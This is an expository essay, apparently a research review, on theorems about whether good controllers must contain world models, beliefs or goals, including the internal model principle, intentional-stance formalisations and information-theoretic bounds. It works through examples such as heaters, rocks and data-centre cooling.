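We can sort the rock's states into two groups. Group A contains "on the beach at an even-numbered time" and "on the seabed at an odd-numbered time", and group B contains the other two combinations. The wave is high exactly when the rock is in group A. The rock moves between the groups by itself, in step with the waves, although only the first wave affected it. By the principle's criteria, the rock contains a model of the waves. The same construction works for any object that has a clock and a lasting trace of the outside world's initial state, if the outside world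 follows a fixed rule.

The example refutes only the idea that the conclusion of Wonham's theorem describes a model in any useful sense, not the theorem itself. Most of the information about the waves is in the sorting of the clock's states, which someone has to work out from the waves' rule. Thobani argues that nobody could use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock has infinitely many states and the lists of states in each group would never end. This is unconvincing for waves that simply alternate, since anyone who can read the clock could apply the short rule "odd or even". It is a much better argument for a complicated outside world, where the sorting would have to contain the whole calculation.

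### Does the controller use the model?

Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions about the target system, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its success at some task. The rock fails because nothing uses its states. The spring's length does affect the ride, since a compressed spring pushes harder, so the spring would meet a condition that required only use. It fails because it responds to the present ground without predicting anything.

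The aisle's oscillator passes the test. Its state determines the cooling, and it moves on to the heat's next value before any error occurs. Shifting the oscillator by a quarter of a cycle could confirm this, because the cooling would at first peak at the wrong time. The integrator is a borderline case. The controller certainly uses w, since raising it by hand from 1 to 1.5 cools the aisle to about 0.04 degrees below target before w recovers. But whether a constant counts as a prediction that the heat will stay the same is largely a matter of definition.

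The charge of triviality holds for the general definition but not for the linear result. A linear controller that achieves perfect regulation through error feedback alone has to use its model of the disturbance, because nothing else can produce the correction once the error is gone. But it can do this without any means of comparing the results of different actions.

### Attempts at repair

AI safety researchers have considered whether the principle could become a selection theorem, which would show that any system that performs well enough on given tasks must have a certain internal structure. The principle would have to be extended to environments with randomness, which the general version cannot cover because it is entirely deterministic. If the servers' load followed a series of coin tosses, no controller running on its own rule could keep matching it. A selection theorem for agents would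 also have to include actions and some measure of how well they work, whereas Wonham's assumptions allow a "controller" that affects nothing.

Another difficulty is that two clocks that both tell the right time are models of each other by the principle's criteria, even though moving the hands of one has no effect on the other. People usually expect a world model to change when the world does, which is in tension with the requirement that a model can run without input. The integrator satisfies both. It holds its value while the error is zero, and if the heat jumps from 1 to 2, the resulting error drives w to 2. But this updating happens outside the target set, where the theorem does not apply. An agent that steers the world from bad states to good ones has to handle the bad ones, so a natural repair is to require a model of the whole world, not only of the target set.

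That may be too strong a requirement. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, 2026) distinguish a model of how an environment would respond to any series of actions from a model of what happens between it and a particular agent. In their example, an environment has a hidden state, 0 or 1. One action resets it at random, the other holds it fixed, and each is followed by a noisy reading. During a long run of holds, every reading shifts the odds on the hidden state, so predicting the results of all possible action sequences takes a model with infinitely many states. But their controller never holds more than twice before resetting, so the odds take only finitely many values, and a finite model predicts everything this controller will encounter. Even if such a controller did its job well, that would be no reason to expect it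 to have a model of what longer holds would do.

Another repair is to make the controller explicitly part of the total system and ask what an observer could infer from the controller's present state and its planned next state. Take two clocks that show only the hour, which have 12 × 12 = 144 joint states. If the first clock is at three and will next be at four, 12 joint states could come next. An observer who also knows that the clocks always agree can narrow this to one, but cannot learn that they agree from the first clock alone. This version applies to the whole system and does not assume that the controller runs independently of its surroundings. But it is in effect a definition, because the result follows immediately from the set-up. It also assumes nothing about the controller's success, so it does not yet connect good performance with having a model.

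Ruffini replaces the dynamical copy with shared information. The complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a regulator is good if the world's output is simpler with the regulator than without it. Let Δ be this reduction in complexity, in bits, and let M be the number of bits that knowing the regulator saves in describing the world. Ruffini assumes that each extra bit of program length halves a program's prior probability. The probability of any particular world and regulator, given the simple output, is then at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), so each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this upper bound.

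This result works for single records and needs neither linearity nor perfect regulation. It makes regulators without models improbable under a particular prior, but does not rule them out. For example, an engineer could install the powerful fans described earlier, which keep an aisle at 20°C at every load when fixed at 80%. Without them, the temperature record could take thousands of bits to describe. The instruction "run at 80%" takes only a few bits, so it can share only a few bits with the world, and M is far below Δ.

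### Control that is good enough

This matters for trained systems because nearly perfect control does not require a nearly perfect copy, as the aisle example shows. When the heat swings as sin t, the temperature swings by 0.71 degrees either way without cooling. The controller with the integrator cuts this to 0.08, a reduction of 89%, though it contains no oscillator. A purely proportional controller can make the swing arbitrarily small if its multiplier is large enough. Wonham acknowledges this and identifies the drawback as high loop gain, meaning a very strong reaction to small errors. High gain can be a serious engineering problem in real equipment, but that does not prove that a model is necessary.

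Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, is a similar case from biology. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) reviews simple mechanisms that produce it. The simplest contain no internal model of the train of pulses they learn to ignore. The review conjectures that perfect rejection of the pulses would require such a model, but notes that partial rejection is enough for organisms and can even be an advantage.

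The principle does not apply to the neural network that cooled the Chinese data centre, for similar reasons. The network had to keep the aisles within a temperature limit, not at an exact temperature. Its inputs also included the power that the servers drew, so it could respond to changes in their heat without generating the pattern of those changes itself.

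## Beliefs and goals attributed by an observer

In 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that, unlike the internal model principle, covers controllers that only have to keep something within a range, whatever their sensors measure. It shows that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently as sensor readings come in. But the beliefs and the goal are parts of the observer's description and need not correspond to any component of the controller.

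The theorem assumes a deterministic world in which time advances in steps. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's internal state. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one applies directly to feedback controllers, and the agent need not observe the whole environment. It is not obvious how to extend the result to random environments.

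### A heater with two states

Suppose a room's temperature is always 1, 2, 3 or 4. At each step, the temperature rises by 1 if the heater is on and falls by 1 if it is off, except that it cannot go above 4 or below 1. The heater then reads the new temperature and switches on if it is 1 or 2, and off if it is 3 or 4.

Suppose an observer wants the room to stay at 2 or 3. The table shows what happens from each combination of heater and temperature that the observer would accept.

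| Now | Next | Still acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| On, 2 | Off, 3 | Yes |
| Off, 3 | On, 2 | Yes |
| On, 3 | Off, 4 | No |
| Off, 2 | On, 1 | No |

The theorem needs four definitions:

- The good set, G, contains the joint states of agent and environment that the observer counts as success. Here it is the four combinations in the table's left column.
- A regulating set, R, is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is there. Here it is {(on, 2), (off, 3)}. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.
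- The belief map, ψ, gives for each agent state the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set. So ψ(on) = {2} and ψ(off) = {3}, and the observer reads "on" as the belief "it is 2".
- The normative map, φ, does the same with the good set. So φ(on) = φ(off) = {2, 3}, which the observer reads as the goal "keep it at 2 or 3".

These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who believed the room was at 2 and ran the heater would expect the room to reach 3. The heater then reads 3 and switches off, and its "off" state stands for the belief that the room is at 3.

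### The proof

A belief map is consistent if it passes the following test for every agent state and every reading. We take all the environment states that the agent supposedly considers possible, work out what each would become after the agent's action, and discard those that would have given a different reading. The belief assigned to the agent's next state must include all that remain. It may include other possibilities too, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

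Suppose the agent is in state x and the environment is in state y, with the pair (x, y) in R. The system never leaves R, so the next pair (x′, y′) is also in R. By the definition of ψ, this means that whenever y is in ψ(x), y′ is in ψ(x′), as the consistency test requires. R is also non-empty, so at least one agent state has a belief that could be true. Since R lies inside G, ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, which means that the agent's supposed belief always implies that its supposed goal is met. Each step also works in reverse, so an agent is a good regulator if and only if this interpretation is available.

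The proof is short because the belief map is the regulating set in another notation. The observer also takes the true rule for how the room responds to heating and uses it as the agent's model. The heater itself has only two states and no record of what heating does. So the theorem does not show that a good regulator contains the kind of world model needed to infer that it has goals.

### Changing the goal without changing the heater

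Suppose the observer decides that 4 is also acceptable. The heater still alternates between (on, 2) and (off, 3), and the observer can keep the same regulating set, so the attributed beliefs stay the same. But both values of the normative map become {2, 3, 4}, which changes the attributed goal from "keep it at 2 or 3" to "don't let it fall to 1". Watching the heater for longer would not help the observer choose between these goals, because the heater's rule fixes what it does at every reading.

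The attributed beliefs also depend on which regulating set the observer chooses. With the larger good set, the observer could add (off, 4) to the regulating set, since the room would then cool to 3 with the heater still off. The observer would then interpret "off" as the belief that the room is at 3 or 4, which is vaguer than the belief attributed before, although the device is the same.

Even a heater wired backwards, which turns off at readings of 2 or below and on at readings of 3 or above, is a good regulator for some good set. It drives the room to 1 or 4 and holds it there, so an observer can interpret it as wanting extreme temperatures. Any deterministic system with finitely many states eventually repeats itself, so an observer could always take the repeating states as the good set. The theorem is therefore informative about a particular system only if someone has chosen the good set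 for an independent reason. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a robot's good set might come from its designer's specification, and an organism's from a hypothesis about its evolution.

### The doorstop and the detective

Artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to explain how such cases fit their theorem. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief map assigns the whole regulating set to that state. The set of door positions may be complicated, but the attributed belief is always that the door is in one of them. The door never leaves the set, so the belief never needs to change and passes the consistency test. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. The fans fixed at 80%, which kept every aisle at 20°C, can be interpreted in the same trivial way.

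Their contrasting example is a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. The beliefs attributed to the detective change as the evidence comes in, and they plausibly match what the detective really knows. Virgo and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the agent is "intertwined" with its environment, and they expect many interesting systems to fall in between.

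Allowing trivial models is a fair way to make the theorem true of every good regulator. But someone who infers a world model from good performance wants to know whether the system is more like the doorstop or the detective, and if trivial models count, good regulation alone cannot show that.

### What would make a model non-trivial?

Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could rate interpretations numerically, but they do not propose a measure. An obvious candidate is the mutual information between the agent's state and the environment's. This is zero for the doorstop and 1 bit in the heater's loop, because if you know whether the heater is on, you know which of two equally common temperatures the room has.

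That would not be enough, because a security camera with a large memory would score far higher than the heater, although the camera controls nothing. A better measure would also check whether the agent's actions depend on the attributed beliefs and whether the outcome depends on those actions. The heater passes both checks. If someone forced it from "off" to "on" at 3, the room would warm to 4 instead of cooling to 2.

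Rajcic and Søgaard show that it can be hard to specify how outcomes depend on actions. They discuss a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system's goal-directedness by how well the hypothesis that it is optimising something predicts its behaviour. A stone in a maze with cheese might look like a perfect cheese-seeker, because it does as well as a stone can. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure avoids this by giving a score of zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply with a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it walks. The mouse makes real choices and passes through different places, so whether it "affects" the outcome depends on how one sets up the problem. This objection seems manageable if the measure compares only the final results of the available actions, which for this mouse are all the same. A doorstop is a harder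 case because the door would close without it, so it does affect the outcome, but only by being there.

A measure should also distinguish beliefs that repeat the latest reading from beliefs that combine many readings. The heater's state is only its last reading sorted into two classes, whereas the detective has to remember earlier clues. The attributed beliefs also depend on the regulating set, so anyone defining a score would have to choose a regulating set or consider all of them.

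Defining goals and beliefs for AI systems is still an open problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for definitions precise enough to measure whether a system has goals or beliefs. In the meantime, it points to the time horizon, the task difficulty at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. This measures how capable an agent is without defining its goals.

### The intentional stance

The theorem belongs to a research programme on as-if agency, which tries to express an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett mathematically. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to reason from its physical make-up, as a cook does about a pot on a hot burner. The second is to assume that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what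 it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

Dennett considers a case much like the doorstop. One could say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett answers that everyone already knew what the lectern would do, and that the beliefs and desires were made up to fit. The intentional stance is worth taking only when it gives predictions that would be hard to get otherwise. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the same reply to the worry that thermometers might have beliefs. On this reply, talk of beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

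By this standard, the two-state heater is a poor candidate for having beliefs, because "on up to 2, off from 3" describes its rule completely and is simpler than any account of what it believes. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy nevertheless ascribes three possible beliefs to a thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no belief to it about whether the heat is on. McCarthy admits that nobody needs this language to understand a thermostat, but he found it useful when the upstairs of the house became too hot. It let him ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, because the cause turned out to be a stuck valve.

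McCarthy also lists criteria for a good ascription. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, the behaviour should make sense given the goals, and there should be no more beliefs than necessary. The last criterion rules out beliefs for stones. McCarthy thought that systems of practical interest would rarely have two equally good but radically different ascriptions, just as a long cryptogram almost never has two solutions.

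Dennett gives a reason to expect this for complex systems. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its states to temperature in particular. Suppose engineers gave it the ability to recognise shivering people by sight, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Fewer and fewer other settings would suit it, until in practice only one interpretation made sense. This argument is about what the system's states represent, and it doesn't show that the system's goals would become equally definite.

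### Mathematical versions of the stance

The immediate predecessor of the belief map is the Bayesian interpretation map. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) assign each internal state of a machine a probability distribution over hidden states of the world. The assignment is consistent if, after every input, the distribution assigned to the machine's new state is the one Bayes' theorem gives.

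One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of input and stores only the difference between their counts. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the inputs. Suppose the observer assumes that one coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, and that the odds start even. Each head doubles the odds on the first coin and each tail halves them, so a stored difference of 3 means odds of 8 to 1, or 89% confidence. If another observer assumes probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the same difference means odds of 27 to 1, or 96% confidence. Both interpretations obey Bayes' theorem at every step, and nothing in the machine favours either. The inputs need not come from a coin, because beliefs can be consistent without being true.

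However, the machine's workings limit which interpretations an observer can choose. If a finite machine could move from any state to any other after any input, it would have only trivial interpretations. So whether a non-trivial interpretation exists depends on the machine, even though the observer chooses which one to use.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals to the beliefs an observer can attribute to a machine. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, an agent must choose actions that earn as much reward as possible while seeing only part of the state of the world. An observer can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if its states stand for correctly updated beliefs and each output is the best action given the current belief. In the paper's worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads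 as the probability that a hidden variable has a certain value. The machine outputs one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. It never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. The paper tests whether an interpretation is consistent, while Dennett's approach tests whether it improves predictions.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what beliefs and goals an observer can attribute to a system from its outward behaviour alone. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The observer imagines an environment and a success event, and may attribute them to the system as its beliefs and goal if its policy makes success as likely as possible in that environment. They show that every system has at least one such interpretation,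 and that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some imagined environment. They construct such an environment by making success permanently impossible after any departure from what the system actually does. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

This is a problem for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) uses the thermostat and other examples to argue that watching behaviour is not enough and that one must consider what a system could do in other conditions. But the observer in McGregor and colleagues' proof already knows all of that and can still attribute a goal to anything. As McGregor and colleagues acknowledge, the attribution that always works is rarely a useful explanation, and their framework cannot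 yet rank attributions from better to worse.

Their work also shows that an observer cannot always attribute beliefs to an agent independently of its goals. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. With probability 0.9, its first step succeeds and leads to room X, where a second success would require action A. Otherwise the step fails and leads to room Y, where success requires action B. The agent cannot tell the rooms apart. It should choose B, because in room X it has already succeeded. An observer who looked only at this choice might conclude that the agent believed it was in room Y, although the agent is nine times as likely to be in X.

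### Are the patterns real?

People are free to take the intentional stance or not, but Dennett argues that how well it predicts is an objective fact. He therefore rejects the idea that beliefs and goals exist only in the observer's mind, even if several interpretations fit. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman answers the telephone, learns that the caller is on the way home with the boss, and asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating each time the car turns or brakes. They would miss the fact that many other routes and movements would have led to the same result.

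In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data. Suppose a picture has 900 black or white dots, in ten rows that alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, stating the rule and the positions of the exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes far fewer. The shorter description is possible whether or not anyone notices it. Similarly, "she wants to win the game" can summarise many chess moves.

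But a real pattern may not be enough to identify the process that produced it. Dennett shows that two different processes can create nearly the same striped picture. One prints perfect stripes and then adds noise, while the other starts with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly makes small groups of neighbouring dots match their majority, so that edges gradually appear. Someone who only wants a short description can reasonably ignore this difference, but it matters for finding out whether a system has a stored goal.

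Dennett also accepts that two interpretations of the same person can be about equally successful overall but differ on an important decision, with no further fact to show which is right. So real patterns do not guarantee a unique set of beliefs and goals.

Virgo and colleagues take a position between the two views, holding that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of a system's dynamics, but that the interpretation itself belongs partly to the observer. This seems right for the heater. Anyone can check that "on" is always paired with 2 in the regulating set, but no fact about the heater makes {2, 3} its goal rather than {2, 3, 4}. A trained system might contain something that settles what its goal is, but regulating successfully would not show that it does.

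*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if Dennett's criterion is right, the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents. This follows if being an intentional agent only means behaving in ways that the intentional stance predicts well. That usefulness is much weaker evidence that the systems store goals, because different mechanisms can produce the same predictable behaviour.

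The stance is also harder to apply to language models than to animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the example of a dog near unattended food. We can assume that the dog wants the food, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. We are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two would explain the same output. According to the paper, the most convincing evidence of an intention to deceive is a model acting against its stated beliefs.

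## When a system must store information about its environment

Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, an observer can attribute beliefs even to a doorstop, which stores no information. Other results concern information that a system must actually have, whether in its memory, its sensor readings or its policy.

### A summary kept for later

Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs Conant and Ashby's theorem by adding a memory. Data X arrive first, and the regulator keeps only a summary of them, M. Later, data Y arrive and determine which decision problem the regulator faces, and it must choose its action using only M and Y. Under certain conditions, M is equivalent to the posterior, meaning the probabilities of the system's states S after updating on X by Bayes' theorem.

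Suppose a controller receives one of four possible booking reports each morning. Each report implies a certain chance that a server room's load will be high that afternoon. At noon the controller learns whether the room will be running cheap or valuable servers. It can then switch on an extra cooling unit at a cost of 1. Without the unit, a high load overheats the servers, which costs 2 if they are cheap and 5 if they are valuable. The unit is therefore worth running when the chance of a high load is above 50% for cheap servers, or above 20% for valuable ones.

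| Report | Chance of high load | Unit, if servers are cheap | Unit, if servers are valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Off | Off |
| B | 30% | Off | On |
| C | 30% | Off | On |
| D | 60% | On | On |

If the servers were always cheap, the controller would need only two labels, one for D and one for everything else. Because either problem may come up, it needs three: one for A, one for B and C, and one for D. Each label corresponds to a different one of the three probabilities in the table, so the label determines the chance of a high load.

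The general proof compares the posteriors that two sets of data give. If the posteriors are the same, the same strategy is best after either set, whatever problem follows, so the smallest summary doesn't distinguish them, as with B and C. If the posteriors differ, and at least one later problem has a different best action under each, an optimal regulator must respond differently, which it can do only if it has stored something different. So two sets of data share a summary exactly when they share a posterior. Wentworth assumes a single best strategy to keep the proof simple, but the conclusion still holds when strategies tie, because a regulator with the smallest summary uses the same strategy wherever it can.

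This goes further than Conant and Ashby's result. The information is in a definite place, and changing it changes what the regulator does. If someone replaced label A with label D, the cooling unit would come on. But the label carries information only about the load, not about what the cooling unit does, so it is not a world model in the sense that step 2 of the inference to goals requires. The controller could use a table with six entries, one for each combination of label and server type, without calculating probabilities. M would include information about the effects of actions only if S did, for example if it were uncertain whether the cooling unit worked and the morning's data gave evidence about this.

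An older theorem by the statistician David Blackwell has a similar structure. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one signal about an unknown state is at least as useful as another to every Bayesian decision maker exactly when adding randomness to the first could produce the second. So if a summary is as useful as the original data for every possible decision, it has lost no information about the state. Both theorems depend heavily on the range of decisions, because a summary that is perfect for one decision can be useless for another.

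### The four conditions in a trained network

Wentworth's conditions are that information arrives in stages, the regulator decides optimally and stores as little as possible, and the later problems are varied enough. The network that cooled the Chinese data centre fits poorly because it has one fixed task, which no later message changes. A network that reads a document and then answers questions about it fits better. One can also treat the training data as X, the trained weights as M, and the inputs the network receives after training as Y.

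Trained networks are seldom optimal, and the proof does not cover nearly optimal ones. Suppose two more booking reports gave a 19% and a 21% chance of high load. With valuable servers, the best actions differ, so an optimal controller must store a different label for each report. But a controller that treated the 21% report like the 19% one would lose only 5 × 0.21 − 1 = 0.05 on average. Training may never remove a loss that small, so a network that performs very well could store a much coarser summary than the posterior.

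Ordinary training also doesn't minimise stored information, because the score it improves usually includes no penalty for storing more. A small memory limits how much a network can store, but doesn't make it store less than that limit. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can use their processed version of every earlier word in the input, so they don't need to compress a document into a short summary.

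Without this condition, only half of the proof holds. An optimal regulator that faces varied enough problems must still store enough information to determine the posterior, but it may also store any amount of other information. A controller that stored the whole booking report would do as well as one that kept three labels. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell a system that has extracted the relevant facts from one that has recorded everything.

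The variety condition is also hard to meet. With two problems, the example can separate only three ranges of probability: below 20%, from 20% to 50%, and above 50%. A report giving a 40% chance would get the same label as B and C, so the label would no longer determine the posterior. Each further yes-or-no problem adds at most one dividing line, so separating every possible probability would take infinitely many problems.

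Training on varied tasks probably leads networks to keep much of the information that improves their scores on those tasks. This claim is weaker than the theorem's conclusion, and much weaker than the commenter's view that networks will use internal models for something like expected utility maximisation. Wentworth assumes that maximisation from the start. The essay proves only its claim about models, though it compares this result to the idea that a limit on information can force a system to contain a mesa-optimiser, a learned component that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own.

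### What sensing can add

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound that needs neither optimality nor minimal storage. It compares a controller that senses the system with "blind" ones that act without sensing anything. Let S be the system's state before the controller acts, S′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's own state, which determines its action. Then

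H(S) − H(S′) ≤ B + I(S;C),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information that the controller gathers about the system can therefore add at most one bit to this baseline.

In the simplest case, the system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, because the two states remain equally likely whether or not it flips the system, so B = 0. A controller with a perfect sensor can flip the system when it is in state 1 and leave it alone otherwise. The system then always ends in state 0, so the controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy.

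If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the system ends at 1 in 10% of cases and the final entropy is 0.47 bits. The controller has removed 0.53 bits of entropy, which equals the information the sensor provides. But a controller does not always remove as much entropy as it gains in information. Suppose the system starts at 0 with probability 0.9, so that its entropy is 0.47 bits before the controller acts. The same sensor and rule again leave it at 1 in 10% of cases, so the controller has gained 0.21 bits of information and removed no entropy.

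The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* groups the possible situations by the controller's state, C. Within each group, the controller always acts the same way, so it does no better than a blind controller that starts from the states in that group. The entropy within a group therefore falls by at most B on average, so H(S′|C) ≥ H(S|C) − B. Knowing C cannot increase average uncertainty, so the overall final entropy H(S′) is at least H(S′|C). The total reduction is therefore at most H(S) − H(S|C) + B, which equals the mutual information I(S;C) plus B.

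B has to cover every starting distribution because the distribution within a group may differ greatly from that of the whole system. *Proof Explained*, a forum post about the theorem, shows this with a guessing game. The state is a string of five binary digits, and the controller names a string. If it names the right one, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise the state becomes one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the state is equally likely to be either of two strings. A controller that sees which one it is can reduce the entropy from 1 bit to zero. The best blind controller guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits. One bit of information therefore lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits, so the bound would be false if B were calculated from only the actual starting distribution.

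With this definition, the bound can be loose. In a version of the game where a wrong guess leaves the state unchanged, B is 1 bit. A controller that sees the first four digits and always guesses that the fifth is 1 reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. From this 2.17-bit reduction, an observer can infer that the controller has at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information, but it has 4. Starting the game only from strings that end in 1 raises the inferred minimum to 3 bits.

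If some available action removes all variation, the bound sets no minimum on the information a controller must gather. In the one-bit case, suppose the controller could also reset the system to 0 from either state. B would then be 1 bit, and even perfect control would not show that the controller senses anything. Fixing the fans at 80%, which keeps the aisle at 20°C at every load, is an action of this kind. In chaotic systems, by contrast, small differences grow quickly. If every available action doubles the range of states that the system might be in, a controller must gather at least one bit at every step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

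Strong performance can therefore prove that a controller senses its surroundings, but only in an environment where blind control works badly. Even then, it proves only that the controller has information about the system's present state, which a thermometer wired to a switch also has. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem could be used to detect a model of how the environment changes, and whether the bound could be restated in terms of expected utility. The obvious restatement can never show that a controller has information, because no sensing controller can beat the best blind one. A controller's average gain in utility is an average over pairs of starting state and action, and a blind controller that always starts from the state in the best pair can take that pair's action every time.

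### What an optimal policy reveals

Harwood and colleagues consider reward summed or averaged over many steps. They put the information that an optimal policy reveals about an environment with n states and m actions at n log₂ m bits, which is 20 bits for 10 states and 4 actions. A full description of that environment takes nm(n − 1) = 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 independent probabilities, each of which would take unlimited bits to specify exactly.

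The proof relies on a symmetry. Suppose two policies differ in a single state, where one runs the fans at 40% and the other at 80%. If the first policy is optimal in some environment, swapping the effects of those two speeds in that state creates a new environment. The second policy produces the same behaviour there as the first did in the original, so it is optimal in the new environment. If the policies differ in several states, the same swap works in each. Every environment has exactly one partner under this swap, and swapping does not change the volume of a set of environments, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of them. Exact ties between policies require such precise coincidences among the probabilities that they take up none of the volume. The example has 4¹⁰ policies, so learning which is optimal gives log₂ 4¹⁰ = 20 bits.

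Writing out the policy also takes 20 bits, 2 for each of ten choices among four actions. The two figures match because the environment determines the optimal policy, so the information the policy gives about the environment equals the observer's prior uncertainty about the policy. Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on an "implicit world model", but a plain list of ten actions contains all 20 bits.

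The figure also depends on what the observer believed at the start. The theorem assumes that all transition functions are equally likely, or at least that relabelling the actions would not change the observer's beliefs. An engineer's beliefs rarely meet this condition, because faster fans are much more likely to cool an aisle than to warm it. Suppose the engineer is already 90% sure of the best action in each of the ten states, with the other three actions equally likely and the states independent. Learning the optimal policy then gives only about 6 bits, and it would give none to an engineer who was already certain of the whole policy.

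The theorem also requires a deterministic, optimal and memoryless policy with access to the full state. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies to future work. The reward must depend only on states, because swapping the effects of two actions would not swap their penalties. The Chinese cooling network's reward included penalties for fan speed and valve opening, so the theorem as stated does not cover that network.

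The figure of n log₂ m is the same for every reward function that isn't constant, so an agent rewarded for cool air and one rewarded for hot air each carry 20 bits about the environment. The symmetry also implies, though the paper does not say so, that every policy is equally likely to be optimal before the observer learns anything about the environment, whatever the reward. So if the observer knows neither the environment nor the reward, and has no reason to think the two are connected, the policy gives no information about the reward.

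For example, suppose an agent always runs the fans at full speed. Perhaps fast fans cool the aisle and the agent is rewarded for cool air, or perhaps they draw in hot air from outside and it is rewarded for warmth. The policy is evidence about the combination of environment and reward, but not about the reward alone. McGregor and colleagues showed that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in some imagined environment. Here, no reward makes any policy more likely than another.

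An observer who knows the environment can infer more from the policy. Anyone who knows that fast fans cool this aisle can rule out a reward for warmth, if the policy is optimal for either warmth or coolness. People usually know a lot about the environments in which they test AI systems, so behaviour can indicate what a system is good at achieving. But this inference depends on knowledge from outside the policy, and the result is still an as-if attribution, not evidence of a stored goal.

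### Memory when nobody announces the rules

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its goal but not how its surroundings will respond. Suppose a controller is installed in one of two buildings and does not know which one. Turning a dial clockwise opens the cold-water valve in one building and closes it in the other. When an aisle reaches 27°C, the controller gets the same reading in both buildings but needs to turn the dial in opposite directions. If it used only the present reading, it would have to act the same way in both. To do well in both, it must have stored some information about how the aisle responded earlier.

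The theorem quantifies this. Suppose the agent's average reward in each building is within ε of the best possible, it meets the ambiguous situation with probability at least ρ, and each wrong action there reduces its reward by at least g. If we ignore discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, the agent can choose wrongly in at most a fraction ε/(ρg) of these situations, or its average shortfall would exceed ε. With ε = 0.05, ρ = 1 and g = 0.5, that fraction is 10%, so the agent turns the dial clockwise at least 90% of the time in the first building and at most 10% in the second. Its goal is the same in both, so only its memory can account for the difference. The probabilities of its memory states must therefore differ between the buildings by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

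Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this result covers agents that are only nearly optimal and allows any kind of memory. It also gives some support to step 3, since the information has to affect the agent's choice. But the information may be a single bit ("clockwise opens" or "clockwise closes"), and the agent need not compare the outcomes of different actions.

The premise is strict because ε measures how far an agent falls short of the best policy for a known environment. An agent that has to experiment first will fall short by however much the experiment reduces its performance. In Yamin and colleagues' own test, an agent in a simulated world called ForkWorld walks down a corridor to a fork and must take the upper or lower arm, as its goal specifies. In some episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped. The corridor gives no clue about which controls are in effect, and when agents first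 reached the fork, a simple classifier trained on their internal states identified the controls only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Because an agent's memory cannot differ between the two cases at that point, the theorem implies that no agent in ForkWorld can get close enough to the known-controls optimum to satisfy the premise.

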